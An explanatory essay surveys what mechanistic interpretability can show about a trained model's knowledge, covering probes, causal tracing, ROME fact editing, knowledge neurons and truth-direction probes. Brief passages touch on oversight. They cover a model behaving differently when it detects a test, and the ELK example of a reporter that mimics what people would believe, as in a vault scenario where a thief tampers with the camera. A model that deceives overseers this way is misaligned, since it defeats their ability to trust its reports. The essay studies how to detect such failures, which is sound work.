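# What mechanistic interpretability can and cannot yet show about what a trained model knows

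## What it would take to show from the inside that a model knows something

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal quantities of a trained neural network represent and how the network computes an output from them. Developers write the training procedure, but that procedure determines what the network can do, and nobody can simply read the result off the billions of numbers that training produces. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the name in 2020, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how its meaning has broadened since. The narrow sense requires the work to identify causes, while the broad sense includes any inspection of a model's internals. Much of the disagreement over what models know comes from this difference, because it is far easier to find a trace of a fact inside a network than to show that the trace affects what the network does.

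A language model can answer a question correctly without having stored the fact. Asked where the Eiffel Tower is, a model with no record of the tower could still say "Paris", because "Eiffel" looks French and Paris is the French city that appears most often in text. Yet by one common definition, given in the survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a model has mastered a piece of knowledge if it answers the corresponding question correctly. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) re-examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes correctly and that researchers had often used to study where models store facts. They judged 510 of them likely to rest on heuristics, such as guessing a birthplace from the sound of a name, and 365 so obscure that the model had probably never memorised them.

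A model's answer can also depend on wording. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) describes a model that completes one sentence about the capital of Germany with "Berlin" and a rephrased one with "Hamburg". It is not obvious whether such a model knows the capital. Looking inside the model might help, but that requires some understanding of its parts.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most current models are transformers, an architecture that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in detail. Each token first becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total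 is the residual stream, and every token position has its own. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", attention at the last token can fetch what earlier layers computed at "Tower". The MLP ("multi-layer perceptron"), which consists of many hidden units called neurons, then processes each position separately. Each neuron compares the stream with its own pattern and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled according to the strength of the match. Ferrando and colleagues compare this to a memory in which the pattern is the key and the added vector is the value. This is one reason researchers looking for stored facts often start with the MLP layers. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into a score for each word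 in the vocabulary.

The patterns, the added vectors and the matrices are weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same whatever the user types. The residual stream and the outputs of neurons are activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. Anything a model has lastingly learned must be stored in its weights, but most interpretability methods analyze activations.

### What the basic methods do

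A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. Say the property of interest is whether a text is about France. The researcher collects activations from many texts, labels them, and fits a vector w and a number b so that

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes out near 1 for texts about France and near 0 for the rest. Here h is the activation, w · h multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Take a toy residual stream of three numbers, with w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −0.5. A text with h = (2, −1, 0.5) gives w · h = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, so p = σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82. One with h = (−1, 1, 1) gives w · h = −2, so p = σ(−2.5) ≈ 0.08. This is a linear probe. A nonlinear probe puts a small network in place of w · h.

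An intervention changes something inside the model and records what happens to the output. Patching copies an activation from one run into another. If inserting the stream from a sentence about the Colosseum into a run about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Rome", the patched activation carried the location. Steering adds a chosen vector, and ablation removes something. In the toy example, removing the part of h that lies along w leaves roughly (1.14, −1.29, 1.07), for which w · h is zero, so the probe now returns σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38 for every text. If the model's answers also get worse, the removed part probably mattered. If they don't, we can conclude little, because redundant copies or other pathways may preserve the behaviour, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns in its subtitle that ablating a single direction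 is not a test of necessity. A more thorough procedure is to train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat.

Probes find only what their designers thought to label. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative called reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts and then try to work out what each part does. Single neurons make poor parts, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers can instead train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to approximate each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The activation at "Tower" might be 3 times one feature plus 1.2 times another, with thousands of others at zero. People or other models then name each feature by looking at the texts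 that activate it. Barez and colleagues caution that many such features may play no causal role, and a second training run can produce a different dictionary.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together perform one computation. In a well-known example, the components are attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. When the input is "A B A B A", some heads locate an earlier "A" and others attend to the token after it, so the model predicts "B". To check a proposed circuit, researchers can replace all activations outside it with reference activations, measure how much of the behaviour remains, and compare the result with that for random sets of components of the same size. A circuit can pass this check and still be only one of several ways the model produces the same output.

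A lens translates an activation into words. The logit lens, published in 2020 by the blogger nostalgebraist, applies the unembedding matrix U to the residual stream h at an intermediate layer, computing Uh as if the remaining layers did nothing. It works fairly well in late layers but badly in early ones, where the network keeps information in a different format. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which adds a correction and computes UJh. The matrix J describes how a small change to h shifts the final residual stream at the same position and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. (Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.) The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

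On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" component for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unspoken step like this, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time on that model. The lens covers only concepts whose names fit in one token, and it may not suit every model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

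### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can be accurate because the activations carry the property in a form that is easy to read, or because the probe learned the task from its own training labels and used the activations only to tell inputs apart. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured the difference by training probes on two tasks. In the real task, probes used activations from ELMo, an early language model that was not a transformer, to give words one of 45 part-of-speech labels, such as noun or verb. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of the same labels and kept it in every sentence, so "dog" might be number 17 wherever it occurred. No language model could have learned that assignment from text, so a probe that does well on the control task must have memorised the labels word by word.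 Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe and activations | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, ELMo first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear with only 10 hidden units, ELMo first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, ELMo second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
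| Linear, network with untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On the real task, the linear and nonlinear probes score almost the same, but the nonlinear one could have got most of its score by memorising. The bottom row shows a more serious problem with reporting raw accuracy. A network whose layers had never learned anything from context came within a point of the trained one, because a word's identity alone is a strong clue to its part of speech. The two networks differ more clearly in selectivity than in accuracy. Hewitt and Liang also found that the nonlinear probe tended to label "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. They suspect that the probe had created this category itself by combining separate cues for plurals and for names.

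Some papers criticize selectivity as a test of probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although other tests had ranked it as the most selective of those compared. The paper argues that selectivity wrongly assumes the activations contain nothing a probe could use to predict random labels. This seems correct, if limited, because the random labels depend on word identity, which activations carry. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed scoring a probe by both its accuracy and the complexity it needs to reach that accuracy. This measures how easily a property can be extracted, rather than whether it can be. Researchers still use control probes. In *Refit the Probe*, probes on shuffled labels for a task about odd and even counts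 scored between 0.498 and 0.502, which is chance, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997.

### Claims that need separate evidence

Even a perfectly selective probe is evidence only that the information is present, because later layers may never use what the probe detected. It is good evidence of that, provided the same probe does clearly worse on an untrained network.

Showing that *the model uses the information* requires an intervention, and researchers have to specify which task the model uses it for. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model short passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" component of its activations for "French". When asked to name the language, the model now said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed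 when a French sentence interrupted the text. "Spanish" showed up in the lens in all four tasks, but swapping it affected only two of them. The model clearly had some other way of tracking the language while it was writing Spanish, so if an intervention on one component has no effect, that does not show that the model ignores the information.

Asking for a piece of knowledge in different ways partly tests whether it *generalises across wordings and tasks*. Saynova and colleagues counted an answer as confident only if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the question. Fierro and colleagues also ask for related facts, questioning whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. Internal evidence can help show whether the model uses the same stored item to answer the different questions. Gurnee and colleagues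 swapped "France" for "China" inside the model, and its answers for the capital, the language and the continent all changed accordingly. Across 192 such swaps of countries, months, animals and number words, the matching answer ranked first 76 times, and 101 times when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were concentrated where the lens had detected the original concept only weakly, so they may be due to the lens as much as to the model.

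A model can represent the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome without taking that to be true, as it does whenever it reads a story in which somebody moves the tower. To show that a model takes a proposition to be true, a researcher would need to find an internal difference between propositions it accepts and ones it merely entertains, and show that this difference governs what the model then says and infers. Philosophers dispute what counts as belief. One definition that Fierro and colleagues formalise requires the believer to accept everything that follows logically from the proposition and nothing that contradicts it. No person meets that standard, and no finite test could check it. A looser definition, which they draw from J. L. Austin, requires only that relevant consequences probably hold, which at least suggests an experiment.

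The hardest claim to support is that the knowledge is absent. Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present, and they count verifying absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods. But they also list it as a misuse of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a model does not encode a property. The probe may be too simple or applied to the wrong layer. A researcher can build a case for absence by searching in many different ways, using methods shown to find the knowledge in a comparable model that has it. The more of these searches fail, the stronger the case, but they still show only that those methods did not find the knowledge.

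Any white-box result needs to be compared with the answers the model gives when questioned directly. If asking the question in a few different wordings gets the same answer as a sparse autoencoder, the internal method has only confirmed what questioning already showed. The result also needs to be compared with the guess of a second model that sees only the input text. Activations contain much of that text, so some methods that describe activations in words may reconstruct the prompt and then draw the obvious inference from it. Barez and colleagues call this failure severe and prevalent among existing methods of that kind. White-box evidence is worth the effort where it beats the second model's guess, or where there is reason to distrust the first model's answers, for instance because it behaves differently when it detects a test.

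### Different kinds of knowledge

Everything so far has concerned factual knowledge, or knowing *that* something is so. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished this from knowing *how* to do something, and work on language models shows why the difference matters for method. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage with lines of a fixed width, and the model continued it with line breaks at about the right column, which it could hardly do without tracking the length. But no numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When they asked the model for the count, it answered 46, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. A researcher who had looked only for a number the model could report would have missed a working skill. Evidence of know-how starts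 with performance on new cases, and researchers then look inside the model for the procedure that produces it.

A model's knowledge of its own state is different again, because the fact it knows is inside the network. In another experiment from the same work, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations. When they supplied the start of an answer in which the model claimed to have detected one, its most likely next word was "elephant". They then planted the vector for "lightning" while the model was reading the user's message, and it reported lightning instead. This worked for most of the concepts they tried. Such a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it changes when the state changes. Otherwise, a model trained on a lot of writing about minds could produce a plausible report without drawing on its activations.

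A person who is asleep still knows where the Eiffel Tower is. Philosophers call such knowledge dispositional, and call it occurrent when the person has it in mind. In a network, this distinction corresponds roughly to the one between weights and activations. A search through the activations on one prompt can miss an answer that the model has everything it needs to produce, as when the character count was missing from the lens until somebody asked for it. A search can also find an answer the model never learned, because a prompt that mentions where the tower stands will put "Paris" into the activations. To find out what the model learned in training, a researcher has to keep the answer out of the prompt and try many prompts, or else examine the weights directly.

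## A fact stored in the weights: where the Eiffel Tower is

When a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so it must come from the weights. In 2022, researchers got a model to state a different fact by changing one matrix in the middle of the network. Such edits do work, but later studies cast doubt on much of what they seemed to show about where the original fact had been stored.

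### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a form of patching called causal tracing. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle), and run the model three times on a prompt that gives the subject and the relation.

In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save the residual stream at every token and layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model can then no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about and will probably answer wrongly. In the restored run, they add the noise again but overwrite the stream at one token and one layer with the value saved from the clean run, and let the rest of the network compute as usual. If "Seattle"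 becomes likely again, that one vector carried enough information to recover the fact. With P standing for the probability of the correct object in each run, the two quantities of interest are

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted).

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the probabilities for a similar prompt about the Space Needle in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring some vector raised the probability to 0.5, its indirect effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the total.

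Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoration helped most in two regions. The first was the final layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. The second was the middle layers at the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle"). Restoring the stream at that token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring only the MLP layers' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

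They also restored the stream while keeping that token's later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring the higher ones helped about as much as before. So the answer evidently depended on how the middle MLP layers processed the subject. Holding attention fixed in the same way produced no such pattern.

Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism to explain these results. As the model processes the end of "Eiffel Tower", the middle MLP layers add memorised information about the tower to the residual stream. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the last token. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

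However, causal tracing intervenes on activations, and a stored fact has to be in the weights. If restoring a vector restores the answer, the information has reached that stage of the computation, but the weights that put it there could belong to several earlier layers. The method is also coarse, because researchers tracing MLP layers usually restore several neighbouring ones together, five or ten in the examples that Hase and colleagues give. Meng and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they changed the weights.

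### Writing a new fact into one matrix

Their editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). An MLP layer has two matrices. The first helps determine how active each neuron is, and the second, W, holds the vectors that the neurons add to the stream. ROME treats W as a memory. The activity of all the layer's neurons at the end of the subject's name is a key k, and the layer's output Wk is the value it returns. In the paper's example, ROME makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris by replacing W with a matrix that returns a new value v\* for the Space Needle's key k\* and changes the values for other keys as little as possible.

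To get k\*, the researchers put 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name and average the neurons' activity at its last token. They find v\* by optimisation, searching for an output vector that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". The search includes a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the Needle remains a landmark. Finally they replace W with

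Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer produces on a sample of Wikipedia text. The added term is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, so all its rows are multiples of one row, which is what "rank one" means. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, as intended. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the overlap (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. Consider a toy layer with two neurons, where C is the identity matrix and k\* = (1, 0). A subject with key (0, 1) has no overlap with k\* and keeps its old value. A subject with key (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6 and receives 60% of the change, even if this was unintended.

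To test how well this works, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. Nearby subjects, such as other things in Seattle, share the old answer, and for these the true answer should remain more probable than the new one.

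| Method | Edit succeeds (%) | Succeeds on reworded prompt (%) | Nearby subjects correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Editing "knowledge neurons" | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The first row shows that GPT-2 XL already preferred the false answer in over a fifth of cases, so some of these edits didn't replace a correct answer. ROME still did much better than the other methods at changing a fact about one subject across several wordings without changing facts about similar subjects. An edit could also affect other statements about the subject. After the researchers inserted the false fact that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model continued "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie" by crediting him with inventing the first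 vaccine. It still gave the same field for another physicist, Robert Millikan.

Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits generalised best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18, within the region they had identified by tracing. They took this agreement as evidence that they understood where and how the model stored facts.

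### What an edit leaves unchanged

ROME edits a fact in one direction only. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by editing GPT-2 XL to give Rome as the capital of Canada. Given "Ottawa is the capital of", the edited model still continued with Canada. Given "Rome is the capital of", it still continued with Italy, but this is weaker evidence because the edit never implied that Rome was no longer Italy's capital.

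An edit could also fail when the prompt used a synonym. Niu and colleagues edited the same model to say that a person with a toothache should see a lawyer. When they wrote "tooth pain" or "odontalgia", the model recommended a dentist. In larger tests on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta, ROME changed the answer to the original prompt in 96% to 100% of cases, but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms. CounterFact could not have revealed the problem with synonyms because, as Hase and colleagues note, its reworded prompts always keep the subject's exact name.

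The toothache result is stronger evidence than the other failure against the claim that ROME had found the stored fact. If the model had learned the two directions separately, an edit to one would leave the other unchanged even if it hit exactly the right weights. A person who knows what dentists do has one piece of knowledge that covers both toothache and tooth pain. But the edit attached a new answer to the activity that one particular word produces, and the other words evidently produced different activity.

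Researchers can also test an edit by checking whether the facts that follow from it change too. Niu and colleagues describe a 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues, who called this property portability. In their example, an edit changes the university Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to Harvard. When asked which city he studied in, the model should then say Boston instead of Dublin. The edits that Yao and colleagues tested carried over to rephrased prompts about 90% of the time, but to such consequences only about 50% of the time.

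An edit that leaves related facts unchanged may still have changed what the model believes. The model may have memorised the university and the city separately instead of working out the city from the university. Editing one would then leave the other in place, and the model would be inconsistent without the edit being superficial. Interventions on activations suggest that consequences can follow when the change is made at the right point. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China", several answers changed together because the swap replaced the subject of the question, so whatever the model looked up next, it looked up for China. ROME keeps the Eiffel Tower as the subject and optimises the new value for one answer about it, so other facts about the tower can stay the same. The swap is still a poor model of a changed belief, because it lasted for only one prompt and left nothing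 in the weights.

In the Curie edit, the vaccine did not follow from the claim that he worked in medicine. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will guess plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence. So when a related statement changes after an edit, the change might come from inference or from loose association. To distinguish the two, researchers have to test the model on something that follows from the edit.

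### Why the place to edit need not be the place of storage

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing results averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact and edited it with ROME at nine layers. They measured an edit's success by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. If editing works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact.

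They found no such relation. Many facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Yet ROME achieved on average 99% of the possible increase at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative at layer 6, at −0.13, and close to zero at most other layers. The layer edited explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result for the particular fact raised that to 94.8%.

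Nearly every edit succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the result held up when Hase and colleagues scored edits on reworded prompts or nearby subjects, and when they used other editing methods, another dataset and GPT-2 XL. They also tried edits with different goals: making the model forget the fact, give it a higher probability, or produce it despite the kind of noise used in tracing. Tracing improved predictions most for the last goal, which they had designed to resemble tracing, but even there it explained only about 3% more of the variance in edit success.

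A possible reason is that a transformer adds together the outputs of its layers. Suppose that when the model reads "Eiffel Tower", layers 5 and 8 each add 2 points for "Paris", and an edit to layer 17 makes it add 9 points for "Rome". The model will answer "Rome", by 9 to 4, although the weights that favoured "Paris" are unchanged. If a prompt refers to the tower by another name, the key may no longer match, the 9 points disappear, and the answer goes back to "Paris". That would look just like the toothache result. Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis: many layers *could* store a given fact, and an edit to one can override what the others contribute. They point out that this does not fit well with the fact that freely swapping a transformer's layers around badly damages it.

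An edit can therefore succeed without changing the original fact, and even an edit that stops a model from giving an answer may only have added something that suppresses it. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing provide different information. Tracing shows where the activations carry information about the answer while the model processes a prompt, and editing shows where changing the weights alters the output. Neither identifies the weights in which training stored the fact. Tracing did reveal the importance of the subject's last token, and ROME works better there than at other tokens.

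An edit may also look different from a fact learned in training. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains how the rank-one form of a ROME update can reveal the edited layer, and how the changed matrix can help identify the relation involved. Facts learned over many small training updates presumably leave no such simple mark. If so, ROME gives a model a new association but may not show how the model stored the old one.

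### Knowledge neurons

A bolder claim was that a fact sits in a handful of neurons. Dai and colleagues (2022) argued that one could trace a relational fact to between two and five of them, which they called knowledge neurons. They scored each neuron by raising its activation gradually from zero to its actual value w̄ and adding up the effect on the probability P of the right answer:

α = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(γw̄) dγ

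Here P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the neuron's activation, and γ runs from 0 to 1. For a single neuron with everything else held fixed, the integral works out to P(w̄) − P(0), so α is how much the probability of the right answer would fall if the neuron were switched off. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly across most prompts for the same fact. Suppressing these neurons made the right answer less likely but mostly left the probabilities of other words unchanged.

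Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, a language model from Google that fills in missing words, they looked for neurons that determine whether the model fills in "this" or "that" rather than "these" or "those". They found one neuron for all the noun pairings with "these" and "those", and another for 93% of the pairings with "this" and 75% with "that". By the standard Dai and colleagues had used for facts, grammatical number was as localised as a fact such as the capital of Canada.

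But the plural neuron seems to have picked up which words tend to go together, rather than grammar itself. Switching it off also made "scattered" less likely. English allows that word with singular nouns, as in "scattered rioting", but it occurs more often with plural ones. Switching off such neurons shifted probabilities but reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of the grammatical tests. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite results from Yao and colleagues in which editing knowledge neurons changed the answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

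Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store complex "token expression patterns" and do not store knowledge. The first half has good support, at least for the neurons they examined, and their results count strongly against the idea that a few neurons hold a fact. Whether the second half is right depends on what counts as knowledge. If knowing that dentists treat toothache requires giving the same answer for tooth pain, then what ROME altered fell short of knowledge. But the unedited model used some combination of its weights to answer both wordings correctly, and an edit that fails to cover both does not show that what the model originally stored was equally narrow.

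### Athletes and their sports

Even if nobody can assign a fact to particular weights, researchers might still be able to work out how a group of layers turns a name into an attribute. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried to do this in *Fact Finding* with Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. They gave it prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. The task suited the purpose because a first name or surname alone is usually little help in identifying an athlete's sport, so the model has to combine the two.

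Using ablations, the team narrowed the lookup down to five early MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons. This smaller network could take the tokens of a name and return the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes. After those layers, a linear probe could read the sport from the residual stream at the end of the name. The team therefore knew roughly where the lookup happened and could read its result, but they could not explain how the neurons produced it. The lookup was not confined to particular neurons or even to one layer, and the evidence went against their simplest hypothesis, that neurons recognise a full name in a single step.

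In a later post of the series, the team at Google DeepMind argued that there may have been nothing simpler to find. They define pure memorisation as a task in which earlier examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers does not tell anyone which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. A network that classifies images, by contrast, can use properties that many images share, such as a vertical edge on the left, and researchers can look for neurons that detect them. In pure memorisation, no shared property helps to predict the answer, so any intermediate step towards it can only be a mixture of facts about individuals.

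One of the team's examples is an imaginary neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge. If a second neuron outputs −1 for James and −4 for Judge, and a positive total means basketball and a negative one baseball, the totals are 2 and −3 and the network classifies both men correctly. Neither neuron could do this alone, because the first is positive for both men and the second is negative for both. The only way to describe what either neuron represents is to list its output for each player. With 1,500 athletes and 50,000 neurons, the complete explanation is a very large table, and such a table exists for any network on any finite set of inputs.

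The argument strictly applies only to an ideal case. The athletes' surnames did carry some information, since a probe on the last token of the name alone did better than guessing, and a model may also associate names from certain cultures with certain sports. Many real facts follow similar rules of thumb, which researchers could hope to find inside the network, along with exceptions that it has to memorise. The team also mention other kinds of explanation, such as tracing an answer back to the training texts that most influenced it. In any case, researchers can still read the result of the lookup. If they want to know *whether* Pythia has stored Jordan's sport, they may not need to know how each neuron contributes.

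### Facts spread over many neurons

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what each neuron contributes to the output, whereas earlier work mostly examined what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to translate the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream into words. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

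The paper's opening example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The neuron adds "John" both when the prompt asks about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it asks about the author of the fourth Gospel. (It adds "John" when its activation is negative, which reverses the sign of its fixed vector.) An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron had not mentioned the name. The neuron seems better described as supplying a name used in at least two unrelated facts, though anyone who found it by studying the Gospel might have called it the place where the model stores the Gospel's author.

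When Shone and Dunlap traced facts in this way, they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, which agrees with the poor results for knowledge neurons and with the athlete study. They also found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and that the model recalls a fact through several paths which a researcher can interpret. So although no single neuron encodes the Eiffel Tower's location, a list of the neurons that help to produce the answer "Paris" should contain recognisable pieces of the fact. Earlier that year, a separate team had also obtained interpretable results from neurons in the same model. Their paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), repeats a case study that other researchers had carried out with learned features, and reports analogous results.

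This is probably compatible with the argument that memorised facts have no readable intermediate steps. Someone who reads "John" from a neuron's output is reading part of the answer after the model has begun to retrieve it. The Google DeepMind team asked why a particular name leads to a particular sport, and a clear output doesn't explain that, because the neuron can still respond to a list of inputs that nobody can summarise. Famous landmarks also have many associations, such as France or iron, that could appear as intermediate steps, whereas the athlete study used names that reveal little.

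How far to trust the readings also depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of the text positions used to compute the Jacobian lens add noise to its average. They offer an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning. Switching neurons off is a check that does not depend on the words the lens assigns to them, but if the model has several paths to the same answer, disabling one may not change the output.

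If facts share neurons in this way, it will be difficult to delete one fact completely without damaging others. Switching off the "John" neuron to delete the fact about the Gospel's author would presumably also weaken the answer about the password cracker, and the model might still produce the author's name through other paths.

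## Whether a statement is true: the search for a truth direction

Studies that traced the Eiffel Tower's location or an athlete's sport looked for one kind of fact at a time. Researchers have also investigated a more general possibility, that a language model's activations may register whether a statement is true in the same way whatever its subject. A researcher who could read that signal could check any statement without knowing where the model stores the relevant fact. If the model asserted something that the signal indicated was false, the researcher would have good reason to suspect a lie. Most of this work searches for a *truth direction*, a vector w for which w · h is high when the activation h comes from a true statement and low when it comes from a false one.

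### What the model holds and what a person would say

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why such a signal might be hard to find even if it exists. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted video, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good. Under some plans the diamond stays where it is, while under others a thief takes it but the camera still shows a diamond because someone has tampered with the camera. The two videos look the same, but a predictor that gets the second one right must in some way have represented the tampering.

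To extract this information, developers could train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. The training would use easy cases, where people can tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on these cases. The "direct translator" turns what the predictor represents about the diamond into an answer, while the "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, which is when the developers most need the truth. If the people who label the training data make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

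A truth probe is a simple kind of reporter. Its labels usually come from people, so it may learn to detect statements that a person would call true rather than statements that are true. Testing the probe on "The city of Paris is in France" can't show which it has learned, because that statement is true and a person would also call it true.

### Three ways to find a direction

Azaria and Mitchell published an early truth probe in 2023. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a three-layer neural network that classified statements as true or false from a language model's activations at the last token. Its training data were simple true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and animals. Haller and colleagues repeated the method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured its AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a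 random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The nonlinear probe and a linear one both reached at least 0.96. The black-box method of showing the model six worked examples and asking it whether the statement was true did too, so on these statements the probes revealed little that the model's answers did not.

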